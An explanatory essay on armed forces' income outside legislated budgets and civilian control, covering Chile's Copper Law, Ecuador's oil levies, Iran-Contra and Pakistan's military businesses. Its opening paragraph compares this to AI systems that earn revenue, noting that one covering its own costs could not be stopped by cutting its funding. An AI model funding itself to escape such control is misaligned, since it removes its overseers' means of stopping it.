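# Military Income Outside the Budget, Reserved Domains, and AI Systems That Fund Themselves

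## What is a reserved domain, and why does it matter who pays the army?

Civilian control of the military is the principle that elected officials, rather than officers, decide what the armed forces are for, how large they are and when they fight. Much of that control depends on money, because an army cannot pay its soldiers unless a legislature votes the funds. Some armed forces also have off-budget income, which is money they receive or spend outside the state budget approved by the legislature. It comes from company profits, land, or a fixed share of a country's oil or copper exports, and Chile, Pakistan, Egypt and Indonesia have long experience of it. Officers who can pay their own bills have less reason to give way when a government threatens to cut their budget. AI systems that earn revenue now raise a similar worry. If such a system controlled its earnings and could cover its running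 costs from them, no human sponsor could stop it by cutting off its funding.

### Reserved domains and military prerogatives

The term "reserved domain" dates from around 1990, when elected governments were replacing military ones across South America. *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings* (Valenzuela 1990, published in book form in 1992) describes reserved domains as areas of policy that elected officials want to control but cannot, because somebody with access to state power threatens, openly or tacitly, a return to authoritarian rule. The officials formally govern the area, but another body, usually the army, makes the decisions.

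Suppose a new government wants fewer generals. The law lets the army draw up its own promotion list, and the commanders have hinted at what might happen if the minister struck out names. If the minister then signs the list unchanged, promotions in that country are a reserved domain.

The threat matters to the definition because elected politicians can also agree to give up control of a policy. In the United States, the Federal Reserve sets interest rates, but Valenzuela did not count this as a reserved domain of the troubling kind, because politicians with a mandate to do so had agreed to the arrangement. Valenzuela also distinguished reserved domains, which each cover one subject, from tutelary powers, which are vague and general. For example, Portugal's Council of the Revolution, which officers dominated, could oversee the government as a whole until a constitutional reform abolished the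 council in 1982.

The related idea of military prerogatives comes from Stepan's *Rethinking Military Politics*, a 1988 study of Brazil and its southern neighbours. Croissant (2021), in *Transforming Civil-Military Relations*, uses the term for formal rights that let the military, in Stepan's words, "structure relationships between the state and political or social society". Croissant distinguishes prerogatives from contestation, the informal behaviour by which officers challenge civilian decisions. In the promotions example, the legal right to draw up the list is a prerogative and the hints are contestation. Ecuador's commanders challenged civilian decisions much more openly in the 1990s, when they sent units into the streets of Quito to oppose privatisation plans, as Grimes and Pion-Berlin (2019) recount in *Power Relations, Coalitions, and Rent Control*.

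Croissant adds that the more prerogatives a military holds, the less it needs to challenge civilian leaders. The absence of open quarrels is therefore weak evidence of civilian control, because a quiet army may be obedient or may already have what it wants.

Such arrangements are common where soldiers have governed. Croissant reports that 29 of the 71 transitions to democracy between 1974 and 2010 began under military rule, and that in 26 of them the armed forces had either some influence or a dominant influence over the process. The armed forces often secured concessions, including budgetary autonomy and control of large business groups. Valenzuela's list of the features of extreme military autonomy also starts with fixed budget lines that elected officials cannot review and exclusive military control over how the budget is spent, followed by promotions, training, doctrine and intelligence.

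An army's autonomy usually varies across such a list. Pion-Berlin (1992), in *Military Autonomy and Emerging Democracies in South America*, graded it as low, medium or high in twelve areas of decision in five countries, reasoning that an army may have full authority over its academies and little over human rights policy. Asking only whether the army obeys is therefore too coarse, and a finding about money may not apply to doctrine or deployments.

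Not every area that officers run is a reserved domain. Valenzuela's definition does not apply if civilians do not want to control military policy, though he thought this implausible and doubted that anyone could tell whether civilians chose not to control the military or lacked the power to. Brazil suggests that it is more plausible than he thought. Kenkel and Jenne (2025), in *Binding militaries to democratic concepts*, find that Brazil's civilian leaders still rely on the military to assess threats, while Chile's have set a broader security agenda of their own. They call the Brazilian pattern civilian deference and cite earlier research that explains it partly by how little politicians gain from learning about defence. An army can thus keep control of a policy area without any independent income because civilians do not take it up.

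### The power of the purse

The power of the purse is the ability of a legislature or government to steer an institution by granting money, withholding it or attaching conditions to it. The English Parliament gave up much of this power in 1685, when it granted James II customs and excise revenues for life. Trade was good and the revenues grew. The king enlarged the army and did not let Parliament sit again after November of that year. After James fled, the Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to raise money for the Crown without a grant of Parliament, or for longer than Parliament had granted it. It also banned a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

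The US Constitution lets Congress raise and support armies, but no appropriation for that purpose may run for more than two years. The whole House of Representatives faces election every two years, so each new House has to decide whether to keep paying for the army. Government lawyers have read the limit narrowly. Justia's *The Power to Raise and Maintain Armed Forces* includes a 1904 opinion that allowed longer payments for the use of a gun patent, because the limit covers the support of troops in the strict sense and not the equipment they use. Congress can therefore commit money to weapons many years ahead, but not to soldiers' pay.

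A threat to withhold money works only if the army needs the money and has nowhere else to get it. Grimes and Pion-Berlin argue, in discussing levies on natural resources, that off-budget revenue weakens the effect of both cuts and increases in the defence budget. If a government tries to buy cooperation with a larger budget, the army values the extra money less because it has other income.

### Where off-budget income comes from

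A military levy gives the armed forces a legally fixed share of the revenue from a natural resource. Grimes and Pion-Berlin count ten countries that have imposed one: Chile, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Venezuela, Indonesia, Myanmar, Armenia, Chad and Nigeria. Chile's copper levy is the best known. Ecuador's armed forces received 8 per cent of oil export revenues, plus almost half of the royalties from a venture with Texaco, until civilian leaders ended the levy in 2008. Oil supplied 10 per cent of the Ecuadorian military budget in 2003 and 2004, when prices were low. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguish these standing levies from one-off transfers, such as Nigeria's occasional use of surpluses from the state oil company to buy arms.

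Other income comes from military businesses, which are commercial enterprises that the armed forces or their foundations own or run. Officers spend the profits at their discretion. Transparency International's *Involvement in the country's economy and politics* lists hotels, farms, chemical factories and food-processing companies among the Egyptian military's businesses. Pion-Berlin noted in 1992 that an army with its own arms factories also depends less on the government's goodwill to obtain weapons from abroad.

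Welfare foundations often serve the same purpose under another legal form. Pakistan's Fauji Foundation and Army Welfare Trust, for example, have charitable status. Military pension funds are similar. Turkey's OYAK, founded in 1961, collects compulsory contributions from officers and invests them in industry, including car making and steel. Because the capital came from officers' pay, a government that tried to take it over would face claims of private property as well as military privilege.

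Armies also hold a lot of land, which they can rent out, sell or build on. Transparency International reports that Pakistan's armed forces misused civilian land for commercial purposes such as housing, and that soldiers in Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo provide security for mines. State contracts are harder to classify. When a transport ministry hires an army-owned firm to build a road, the legislature has approved the money for the road, but the profit goes to the armed forces.

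Hidden subsidies lower a military business's costs without bringing in cash. If a civilian bakery sells bread for 100 and pays 40 in wages and 10 in tax, a military bakery with the same sales, conscript bakers and a tax exemption keeps most of that 50, and nobody records a transfer. The defence budget pays for the bakers' food and housing. Anyone who adds up only the declared profits of military businesses will therefore misjudge what they cost the public.

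None of this shows that armies had the income before they had the power. In *Taking Care of Their Own*, a dissertation on soldiers in business, Prina finds that leaders give enterprises to their armies to lower the risk of a coup, which suggests that those armies were already dangerous.

### Size, discretion, guarantee and secrecy

Four properties of independent income determine how far it weakens the power of the purse. Size is the share of the institution's needs that the income covers, and discretion concerns who decides how to spend it. Guarantee is how hard the income is to take away, and secrecy concerns who can see it.

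A hypothetical example shows how they interact. An army needs 100 a year: 60 for pay and pensions, 25 for fuel, food and repairs, and 15 for weapons. Parliament has been approving the full 100 but now threatens to cut 20. It could let the generals choose where the cut falls, or it could take all 20 from pay and forbid them to move money between spending categories.

| The army's own income | Shortfall after a general cut of 20 | Shortfall after a cut of 20 in pay | Largest general cut it can absorb |
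|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30, free to spend | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 30, weapons only | 5 | 20 | 15 |

The army with no income of its own must either give up something worth 20 or reach an agreement. If the generals have 30 to spend freely, they can cover the shortfall and have 10 left.

The weapons-only army has the same 30 of its own income, but the money helps it much less. It can use 15 to buy all the weapons it needs, which frees 15 of parliament's money for other uses. The other 15 of its income can only buy weapons it had not planned to buy. After a general cut, it has 80 to cover 85 of pay and running costs. After a cut in pay funding, it is short by the full 20 for wages, even though it has more than enough for new equipment. An army with only 15 of income that it could spend on anything would do as well after the general cut and better after the cut in pay funding.

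The restriction works only to the extent that the budget is detailed. If the army had needed to spend 30 a year on weapons, the earmarked income would have freed 30 of parliament's money for other uses. The generals would then have been as safe from a general cut as if they could spend the income freely. A parliament that votes a single lump sum loses most of the benefit of an earmark.

Money outside legislative control can also be used to influence legislators. Until 1998 Ecuador's defence ministers, who were military officers, controlled discretionary funds that, according to Grimes and Pion-Berlin, served to buy legislators' loyalty and help the budget pass. Officers do not always control such money. In Venezuela the presidency alone managed a fund that passed oil money to the armed forces, without oversight by the National Assembly. SIPRI estimates that off-budget transactions raised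 military spending there 26 per cent above the approved level between 2005 and 2015. That money weakened the legislature but, if anything, strengthened the president's hold on the army.

The 30 matters only if it is guaranteed. If parliament can abolish the income by a simple majority in the same week it cuts the budget, the generals have gained very little. If abolition requires a constitutional amendment or the votes of parties friendly to the army, they can plan on having the money. The income can also fall with commodity prices, so some levies have a funding floor, a legal minimum that applies whatever the price.

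Secrecy also matters because a parliament that knew about the army's 30 of off-budget income could vote 70 from the start. A cut of 20 would then leave the army with 80, so the threat of a cut would work again, although parliament could never withdraw more than 70. A parliament that does not know about the income keeps voting 100, and its members cannot explain why the generals ignore the threat. Researchers also have trouble seeing this income. Pion-Berlin's 1992 measure of budgetary autonomy used annual defence disbursements and the military's share of central government spending, and neither figure captures income that bypasses the budget.

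### A small secret fund: the Iran-Contra affair

An income of 3 would not protect the army in the example from a cut of 20, but it would pay for an operation costing 3 that parliament had forbidden. Something similar happened in the United States in the 1980s.

In October 1984 Congress barred the CIA, the Defense Department and other agencies involved in intelligence from supporting the military operations of the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign policy, kept the rebels supplied with money that Congress had not approved. The congressional committees investigating the affair reported in November 1987 that the president, the national security adviser and the council's staff had secretly raised $34 million from other countries. Private donors gave another $2.7 million. Richard Secord, a retired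 general, and Albert Hakim, his business partner, ran the Enterprise, a network of companies and Swiss bank accounts with its own aircraft, airfield and ship. It took in nearly $48 million, some of it from secret sales of American arms to Iran, and at least $3.8 million of the proceeds from those sales went to the Contras. Oliver North, the council staff member at the centre of the operation, testified that the director of the CIA had wanted a lasting, self-financing organisation like it for other covert work.

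The United States was spending more than $250 billion a year on defence. The Enterprise's income was less than 0.02 per cent of that, far too little to shield any armed service from a budget cut. But Congress had used the power of the purse to stop one activity, and a few tens of millions of dollars were enough to keep it going.

The people who evaded Congress worked for an elected president, so the affair is evidence about legislatures and hidden money, but not much evidence about armies that defy civilians. Eight Republican members of the committees dissented from the report. They rejected the majority's view that officials had shown contempt for the law, blaming mistakes of judgement instead, and argued that Congress had itself intruded on the president's powers over foreign policy. Neither side disputed that the money had flowed without Congress's knowledge. The arrangement collapsed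 after outsiders began to discover it. Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane in October 1986, and a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales a month later.

When the income is a standing entitlement, legislators still have to vote to end it after it has been exposed. They like to know what a reform will do before they support it, as Grimes and Pion-Berlin point out, but with a military levy they often cannot find out. The payments are off-budget, few civilians have the expertise to advise legislators, and officers who know the figures may use secrecy laws to withhold them.

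## How did Chile's copper law guarantee the armed forces' income, and why did it last so long?

The full text of the law that gave Chile's armed forces a share of the country's copper income was secret from 1958 until December 2016. According to Grimes and Pion-Berlin, copper supplied an average of 29 per cent of the military budget between 2000 and 2016, and 53 per cent in 2006. The centre-left coalition that took office when democracy returned in 1990 wanted to change the law from the start, but Congress did not vote to abolish it until July 2019.

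### From a naval dispute to a guaranteed share of sales

Chile and Argentina both claimed Snipe, an islet in the Beagle Channel at the southern tip of South America, and their dispute over it led to the Copper Law. Chile built a navigation beacon there in 1958. Argentina destroyed it and put up its own, Chile took that one down, and an Argentine destroyer then landed eighty marines. Chile sent warships, and the two countries came close to fighting. President Carlos Ibáñez's government enacted the law to pay for a larger fleet.

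Chile had earmarked money for weapons before the copper law. Carrasco Astudillo (2025), in *La paralización del mecanismo de financiamiento de las capacidades estratégicas*, traces the practice to 1938, when a law set aside 90 per cent of the rent from state land in the far south for military equipment and other urgent needs of the services. The 1958 law taxed copper mining profits at 15 per cent.

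In this first form the law gave the armed forces little protection. Eduardo Frei Montalva, president from 1964 to 1970, opposed an arms build-up, and his government withheld money due under the law. Between 1965 and 1970 the army lost $17.8 million, the navy $20.4 million and the air force $30.7 million. In 1969 General Roberto Viaux shut himself in with the Tacna regiment in Santiago to demand more resources for the armed forces.

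The military regime of Augusto Pinochet, which took power in 1973, made the income much more secure. The levy became 10 per cent of the value of copper exports by Codelco, the state mining company, and a 1987 law extended it to everything Codelco sold abroad. A levy on sales takes more than a tax on profits. If a company spends 90 to produce copper that it sells for 100, a 15 per cent tax on profits takes 1.5, while a 10 per cent levy on sales takes 10, the whole profit. The company also owes the levy in years when it makes a loss.

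The regime also set a minimum annual payment, which was $90 million between 1975 and 1984. The 1987 law raised it to $180 million. If Codelco's foreign sales then came to $1.5 billion, the levy yielded $150 million and the treasury had to add the other $30 million.

The money went from Codelco through the central bank to the treasury, which paid it into separate accounts belonging to the army, navy and air force. The ministers of finance and defence had to approve the spending by decree before the treasury paid, so elected governments had some say over the purchases, more than they have over the profits of a military business. But they could not move the money to schools or hospitals. Congress had no part in the process.

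Copper money could buy only weapons and their upkeep, so parliament could still cut the money for officers' pay. In February 1990, weeks before handing over power, the outgoing regime issued an organic law on the armed forces that barred later governments from budgeting less for defence than in 1989, after adjusting for inflation. The ordinary defence budget therefore had a guaranteed minimum, as the arms money did.

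When copper prices rose in the 2000s, Codelco's payments rose well above the minimum. It paid $1.2 billion in 2009, $1.3 billion in 2010 and $1.6 billion in 2011, and the 2011 payment was almost nine times the minimum. The services could not spend it all. By 2012 they had an estimated $4 billion in reserve, while Codelco's debts were growing.

### Why repeal failed after 1990

The centre-left coalition, the Concertación, governed from 1990 to 2010. To change the Copper Law it needed four-sevenths of the members of each chamber, and the electoral system it had inherited gave every district two seats, which usually went one to each side. Grimes and Pion-Berlin count the coalition's seats as follows. (They put the threshold in the lower house at 68, but four-sevenths of 120 is 68.6, so a bill needed 69 votes.)

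| Year | Concertación deputies (69 of 120 needed) | Concertación elected senators (22 of 38 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 69 | 22 |
| 1994 | 69 | 21 |
| 1998 | 70 | 20 |
| 2002 | 62 | 20 |
| 2006 | 65 | 20 |
| 2010 | 57 | 20 |
| 2014 | 67 | 21 |

These figures leave out the unelected senators, so they overstate how close the coalition came to success. Eight appointed members sat in the Senate until 2006, along with former heads of state. The outgoing regime had chosen the first appointed senators. With 46 senators, a bill needed 27 votes, and the Concertación had 22 at best.

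The right-wing parties, later grouped as the Alianza, had campaigned in 1988 for Pinochet to stay in power, so their support for the army at first is easy to explain. After British police arrested Pinochet in London in 1998 over human rights abuses, the Alianza began to distance itself somewhat from the armed forces to win moderate voters. In 2005 it joined the Concertación in amending the constitution to remove the appointed senators, reduce the powers of the military-dominated National Security Council and let the president dismiss commanders.

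The Alianza still refused to give up the copper levy. Grimes and Pion-Berlin argue that as long as the transfer was automatic and hidden, nobody had to defend military spending in public. Without it, the Alianza would have had to call for higher taxes or for taking money from health and education to pay for weapons. This account is plausible, but it rests mainly on what the parties stood to lose and on one Chilean analyst's work from 2012, not on any known statements by party leaders.

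The armed forces also objected, because they distrusted annual budget debates. Aircraft and ships take years to order and pay for, and the military expected legislators to prefer spending that wins votes.

The timing also shows how narrow the levy's protection was. Copper's share of the military budget peaked in 2006, the year after the armed forces lost some of their most important political privileges. For Congress, arms purchases remained a reserved domain, but the levy did not stop civilians from taking control of top military appointments.

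### Two failed bills, a fraud and the repeal

President Ricardo Lagos proposed repealing the Copper Law in July 2000 as part of the larger package of constitutional changes, but the repeal was dropped from the package. In 2009 President Michelle Bachelet sent Congress a separate bill that provided for twelve-year strategic plans and multiyear budgets. The bill set no minimum level of funding and did not commit the state to funding four years at a time. The armed forces objected to both omissions, the Alianza agreed with them, and the bill never came to a vote.

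The next attempt came from Sebastián Piñera, the first president from the right-wing Alianza. His bill kept much of Bachelet's plan, gave Congress a role in debates about military capabilities and, according to a newspaper headline of the time, added a floor of 70 per cent of what the forces had spent in 2006–2010. The Chamber of Deputies passed it in 2012 with 91 votes, over twenty more than required. Senators from Piñera's coalition then refused to put it to a vote, and it stayed in the Senate until 2018.

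Meanwhile, investigators uncovered the fraud that became known as Milicogate, after a slang word for soldiers. Between 2011 and 2013, a group of officers had used copper money to pay for military vehicle repairs that never took place. SIPRI reports an estimate that irregular purchases between 2010 and 2014 diverted about $11 million, which is less than 0.3 per cent of what Codelco paid in 2009–2011 alone. The scandal mattered mainly because it showed what could happen in accounts that Congress could not examine. A congressional commission recommended repealing the law. The Senate voted unanimously to publish its text, and Chileans could read all of it by the end of 2016.

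Codelco's finances gave politicians another reason to abolish the law. Copper prices had fallen, and the government was putting hundreds of millions of dollars into the company, partly to help it pay the levy. Sherwood reported in *Chilean lawmakers abolish law requiring Codelco to finance military* that Codelco needed to invest nearly $40 billion over ten years to keep its ageing mines productive. Piñera, by then in his second term, called it "absurd" that strategic military spending should depend on the price of copper.

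In 2019 Congress passed the bill that had stalled in the Senate, with important amendments. Fundación Jaime Guzmán (2018), a think tank close to the right-wing UDI party, described the changes while the bill was before Congress. A dedicated fund would replace the earlier version's multi-year budget and pay for a four-year investment programme. Each year Congress would debate only the fourth year of the programme, so the armed forces would always know what they were due to receive in the first three, a commitment that Bachelet's bill had lacked.

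### What replaced the levy

The law of September 2019 phases out Codelco's payments. The company still pays 10 per cent of its export revenue until 2028, then 7.5 per cent in 2029, 5 per cent in 2030, 2.5 per cent in 2031 and nothing from 2032. The money now goes into the general budget, where the government can spend it on anything.

The Multi-year Fund for Strategic Defence Capacities now pays for weapons and related buildings, and a smaller Strategic Contingency Fund covers emergencies. The multi-year fund receives whatever the annual budget law grants it, plus a one-off transfer equal to 55 per cent of the copper money held in the treasury at the end of 2017.

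The government signed the fund's detailed rules in May 2024, but the official gazette did not publish them until February 2026, more than six years after the law. *Aprueba Reglamento de Financiamiento de las Capacidades Estratégicas de la Defensa Nacional* (Diario Oficial, 2026) puts the fund under a council of five: the undersecretary of defence, who chairs it, the undersecretary for the armed forces, and one representative each of the defence minister, the finance minister and the president. The armed services have no seats, though the council can invite their staff to attend meetings without a vote.

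Two features of the old system survived. The first is a minimum contribution. Part of each year's contribution is a "basal" amount, which must be at least the average of the basal contributions paid in over the previous six years. If a government pays $480 million a year for five years and $780 million in the sixth, and counts the whole sum as basal, the minimum for the following contribution is $530 million. One unusually large contribution therefore raises the minimum for later governments.

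But the average includes only money that has reached the fund. If the fund received nothing in four of six years and $480 million in each of the other two, the floor would be $160 million. A transitional article of the 2019 law sets the basal amount for now, so those missed payments have not yet lowered the floor.

Secrecy has also survived. The armed forces can use the money only after the defence and finance ministers approve it in a secret joint decree. Chile's Comptroller General, the state auditor, normally checks that a decree is legal before it takes effect, but it only registers these decrees. SIPRI notes that the auditor can examine the fund's transactions, a clear improvement on the old accounts, but that the public will still not learn how much the state actually spends on arms. Congress receives some figures in confidence, including the amount of the fourth-year contribution,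 according to notes to the 2026 budget bill from Dipres, the finance ministry's budget office.

### How the fund has worked up to 2026

On paper the armed forces had exchanged one guaranteed income for another, but the fund was empty for years. Dipres' *Serie histórica años 2021* lists no income or spending for it from 2021 to 2024. The 2024 budget law expressly suspended the contribution and the transfer of the old copper balances. Libertad y Desarrollo (2023), a free-market think tank, reproduced the clause when President Gabriel Boric's government proposed it.

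The 2025 budget finally allocated money to the fund, $488.4 million according to Dipres' *Ley de Presupuestos Año 2025*, but the treasury was slow to pay. The fund's balance was zero until the last quarter of 2025 and stood at $248.9 million at the end of the year, about half of the allocation, according to Dipres' *Fondo Plurianual para las Capacidades Estratégicas de la Defensa* (2026). The government budgeted another $490 million for 2026. By the end of February the fund had earned $1.1 million in interest but had received no new transfer, according to Dipres' *Informe Ejecución Mensual Periodo 2026*. Libertad y Desarrollo (2025) pointed out that the 2026 budget bill postponed the contingency fund's money for the third year running.

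Carrasco Astudillo argues that these suspensions may be unconstitutional, because a budget law lasts one year and should not override a permanent statute. He compares them with Frei Montalva's refusal to hand over the copper money in the 1960s and warns that the suspensions weaken Chile's ability to deter an attack. The comparison holds in that both times the armed forces did not receive money they had a legal claim to. But Frei's government acted alone, whereas Congress approved the recent suspensions in the annual budget. Anyone who wants elected officials to control military spending could see the suspensions as a sign that the reform was working.

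The finance ministry treats the money as an obligation. Dipres' *Información complementaria de gastos establecidos por leyes permanentes* classes $488.4 million of the fund's 2026 budget as spending that a permanent law requires. The copper levy imposed a similar obligation, but it brought in cash automatically whenever Codelco sold copper abroad. Now the treasury must make the payment, and a government short of money can ask Congress to delay it.

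President José Antonio Kast, a right-wing politician who took office in March 2026, has chosen to spend more on defence. On 24 September his defence minister, Fernando Barros, exempted defence from the government's spending cuts, which were 3 per cent in other areas. *Gobierno excluye a Defensa de los recortes presupuestarios y anuncia histórica inversión* (Carvajal Vega, 2026) reports that investment would double and that the state would, for the first time, make the full contribution under the 2019 law. *Aviones, helicópteros y tanques* (24 Horas, 2026) reports that Barros spoke of plans reaching to 2043 and justified them with the armed forces' old argument that decisions about warships and combat aircraft outlast a single government.

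The budget bill for 2027 followed in October. Hansen (2026) calculated in *Presupuesto 2027* that the peso portion of the defence ministry's budget would rise by 10.3 per cent and the much smaller dollar portion by 53.7 per cent, to $197.9 million. Cooperativa's *Propuesta del Gobierno establece alza de 7,6% de presupuesto en Defensa* (2026) gave the overall increase as 7.6 per cent, with the largest rise, 9.8 per cent, for the air force. Hansen's figures exclude the multi-year fund, which is in the treasury's part of the budget.

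El Mostrador's *Menos plata para todo… excepto Defensa* (2026) connected the increase with a diplomatic quarrel over Argentine remarks about Chilean sovereignty in the far south and the Strait of Magellan. In 1958 another dispute with Argentina in the same region had led to a secret tax that lasted six decades. In 2026 the government put its increase into a budget bill, where opponents could see it and vote against it. The 2019 law's guarantee has so far been weaker than its wording suggests. It has produced nothing, then a partial payment, then a promise of the full sum, depending on who was governing.

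### Ecuador, and a test of the coalition theory

Grimes and Pion-Berlin compare Chile with Ecuador because both had powerful armed forces that had governed, left office on good terms and kept a share of the revenue from a major export. At the time of their study, Ecuador had abolished its levy and Chile had not. They attribute the difference to coalitions in the legislature, arguing that reform succeeds when civilians who want it can gather more votes than the military's allies.

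Ecuador's armed forces had few such allies. They relied on having an officer as defence minister and on the threat of force. In December 1999 President Jamil Mahuad let one of the military's two oil levies, the share of royalties, expire. He also proposed cutting the military budget along with wider austerity measures, and protests grew. In January 2000 junior officers under Colonel Lucio Gutiérrez joined indigenous protesters and overthrew Mahuad. The officers gave the end of the levy as one of their reasons. The head of the armed forces, General Carlos Mendoza, soon dissolved their junta and installed the vice-president, Gustavo Noboa.

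Noboa then compensated the armed forces with $150 million, although the expired levy had earned them only $80 million in 1998. Cutting the levy did not by itself cause the coup. Ecuador was in a severe banking crisis, and the indigenous protesters were not marching over the army's oil income. But the episode shows how a military that loses income by law can recover it through force, or through the government's memory of it.

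The recovery did not last. Noboa tried to replace the expired levy permanently, but Congress allowed the armed forces 45 per cent of the royalties only until 2003, with no renewal. The other levy, on oil exports, continued, and Gutiérrez kept it after winning the presidency in 2002. Rafael Correa, elected in 2006, appointed the country's first civilian defence minister and won a majority in an assembly to write a new constitution. The armed forces sought support from the parties, but Gutiérrez's party, which had the closest ties to them, won only 7 per cent of the seats. The assembly abolished the oil earmarks in April 2008, and voters approved the new constitution that September.

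Grimes and Pion-Berlin also considered whether levies end once the border disputes that justified them are settled. Chile and Argentina settled the Beagle dispute in 1984, and Ecuador made peace with Peru in 1998. Chile's levy continued for another 35 years and Ecuador's for ten, so the peace agreements do not explain when the levies ended.

Their article appeared in July 2019, the same month Chile's Congress voted for repeal. They had noted that the military's coalition was weakening, but thought it quite possible that any new bill would fail like the earlier ones. The vote turned their example of failed repeal into a successful one, and so provides an unplanned test of their argument.

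Part of the theory fits this case well. Nobody seized power or threatened to, and the outcome depended on votes in Congress. SIPRI reports that centre-left parties held a majority in both chambers in 2019, but the new rules amended the organic law on the armed forces, which still required a four-sevenths majority. The change therefore needed votes from the right, which had refused them in the Senate in 2012.

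The theory is less convincing about why the right agreed to the reform. In Ecuador a new majority defeated the armed forces and their few allies, whereas in Chile a right-wing president led the reform, and the final law met the objections that had blocked Bachelet's bill. It gave the armed forces a minimum level of funding and a four-year budget horizon, and it kept the details of arms purchases secret. Right-wing legislators could vote for it without having to argue for the whole arms budget again every year. Milicogate and Codelco's debts had also made the old law harder to defend.

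Seat counts made before the vote gave no clear sign that the right would lead a broad agreement. Grimes and Pion-Berlin could reply that the scandal and the debts weakened the pro-military coalition, so their theory still applies. But if a coalition counts as weak whenever its members change their minds, the theory fits any result and so can't predict one. Seat counts are a fairer test because they can be made before the result is known.

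Based on only two countries, allies in the legislature seem to have affected the terms of abolition as much as its likelihood. Chile's reformers needed the votes of the armed forces' allies, and the military received a fund with a minimum contribution in exchange for losing the copper levy. Ecuador's armed forces had almost no allies in the assembly, which removed the oil earmarks outright.

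## How does Pakistan's army earn money, and what does the money protect?

Pakistan's armed forces earn money through charities, housing authorities and army units that sell services. A government that wanted to take this income away would face a different legal obstacle in each case. The visible benefits go largely to individuals and families, and include hospitals and schools for veterans' families, jobs for retired officers and building plots for serving officers. Chile's military, by contrast, was legally entitled to a fixed share of copper exports and could spend it only on weapons.

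### Charities, housing authorities and contractors

The largest of these bodies is the Fauji Foundation, named after the Urdu word for soldier. It grew out of a British fund for veterans of the Second World War. After independence, Pakistan invested its share of the fund in a textile mill instead of paying it out. Since 1954 the foundation has been a charitable trust for former servicemen and their dependants. It now holds shares in fertiliser, cement, gas, food and banking companies.

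Zamir's *As UAE shows interest, what's the true size of listed Fauji group* put the combined market value of the group's seven listed companies at about $3.3 billion, but other shareholders own much of that. The foundation owns roughly two-fifths of the shares in each of the two largest companies, Fauji Fertilizer and the gas producer Mari Energies. Those stakes were worth about $1 billion of the two companies' combined value of nearly $2.5 billion.

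| Body | Legal form | Who runs it | Main income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fauji Foundation | Charitable trust | A committee under the defence secretary, with a retired general as managing director | Company profits |
| Army Welfare Trust | Registered society, founded in 1971 | Army headquarters | Property, farms and companies under the Askari brand |
| Defence Housing Authorities | Statutory bodies, one for each city or area | The defence ministry and serving army commanders | Sale of building plots |
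| Frontier Works Organization | Army engineering body, founded in 1966 | Serving officers | Construction contracts and road tolls |
| National Logistics Corporation | State body, founded in 1978 | Serving officers, under the planning ministry | Freight, construction and border terminals |

The air force and the navy have smaller foundations of their own, Shaheen and Bahria.

A cabinet could legally close the two contractors or stop hiring them, and legislators could amend the housing authorities' statutes. The Fauji Foundation is better protected, because a finance minister who wanted its shares would have to take property from a veterans' charity. Officers control those shares in practice, whoever legally owns them. Retired generals have usually served as defence secretary, and serving officers sit on the foundation's committee.

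The housing authorities differ from the companies because much of the gain goes straight to individuals. An authority acquires land at the edge of a city, adds roads and water, and divides it into plots. Officers get some plots well below market price and can sell them to civilians. If an officer pays Rs2 million for a plot and sells it for Rs20 million, the Rs18 million gain never passes through a military account. The system also attracts fraud. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) reports that in 2016 anti-corruption investigators arrested two former army men on accusations of selling illegal allotment certificates for the Islamabad authority.

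### Siddiqa's theory of "milbus"

Ayesha Siddiqa, a Pakistani political scientist, coined the word "milbus", short for military business, for capital that benefits members of the armed forces personally. Her book *Military Inc.* (2007) is the best-known study of the subject. According to a summary by GSDRC, a research service on development, milbus mainly benefits officers and does not appear in the defence budget or other records. The term covers companies as well as personal gains, such as an officer's profit on a building plot.

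Siddiqa argues that Pakistan's governments after 1947 brought the army to the centre of politics by failing to deliver social and economic development and relying on national security for their legitimacy. Officers used that position to acquire land and businesses. These assets depend on official favours, such as cheap land and state contracts, which a strong elected government could withdraw. Officers therefore have a personal reason to hold on to power, whether they govern directly or control the people who do.

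That last step is the hardest to confirm. The army took power in 1958, 1977 and 1999, and none of these coups followed a threat to its businesses. In 1999 it acted after Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif tried to dismiss the army chief. Most of the businesses also came after the army had first taken power. It had governed the country for years before it founded the Army Welfare Trust, and a military government set up the Karachi housing authority in 1980.

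Siddiqa could reply that officers have not had to fight for the businesses because no recent elected government has seriously tried to take them. In an interview for *Pakistan's deep state* (2025), an article in the Indian magazine The Week, she said that the political class does not challenge the military to account for itself. But if nobody has threatened the businesses, the record fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the army is powerful for other reasons and the businesses are among the rewards.

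The army gained its most recent powers through parliament. In November 2025, parliament passed the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the constitution, which gave the army chief, Asim Munir, a second post as commander of all three services. The post carries lifetime immunity, as El Hashimi recounts in *From military rule to military power*. In August 2026, while the opposition walked out, parliament passed another law that gave him operational command over the forces, including personnel matters. Company profits may have made these powers more attractive, but they do not explain how the army obtained them.

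Estimates of the size of milbus vary widely because they measure different things. The Carnegie Endowment cites Siddiqa's figures of $10 billion in land and $10 billion in private assets. Euromoney, a finance magazine, values the three services' businesses at more than $25 billion but gives no source. Both estimates are far above the market value of the listed companies. Land explains part of the difference, and an army can't spend land its officers own privately.

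### Where the profits go

Fauji Fertilizer publishes its accounts, which allow a rough estimate of the foundation's income. El Hashimi gives the company's net profit for 2025 as about Rs73.6 billion, up from Rs64.7 billion the year before. If the company had paid out all of its 2025 profit, the foundation's share would have been about Rs30 billion, or just over 1 per cent of Pakistan's 2025–26 defence budget of Rs2.55 trillion. Even if the foundation had received three times that amount from its other companies, the total would have been less than 5 per cent of the budget, far below copper's average share of 29 per cent in Chile.

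By this measure, the Fauji Foundation could not protect the army from a serious budget cut, but it has not had to because elected governments rarely attempt one. Until 2008, they gave parliament little more than a single figure for the defence budget. Defence spending was already a reserved domain, and the businesses give the army benefits that a budget does not easily provide.

Part of what they add is welfare. The foundation runs hospitals, clinics, schools and training centres, and it pays stipends to the children of former servicemen. It mostly serves the families of ordinary soldiers. These services add to a large public programme of military pensions, for which the state separately budgeted Rs742 billion in 2025–26.

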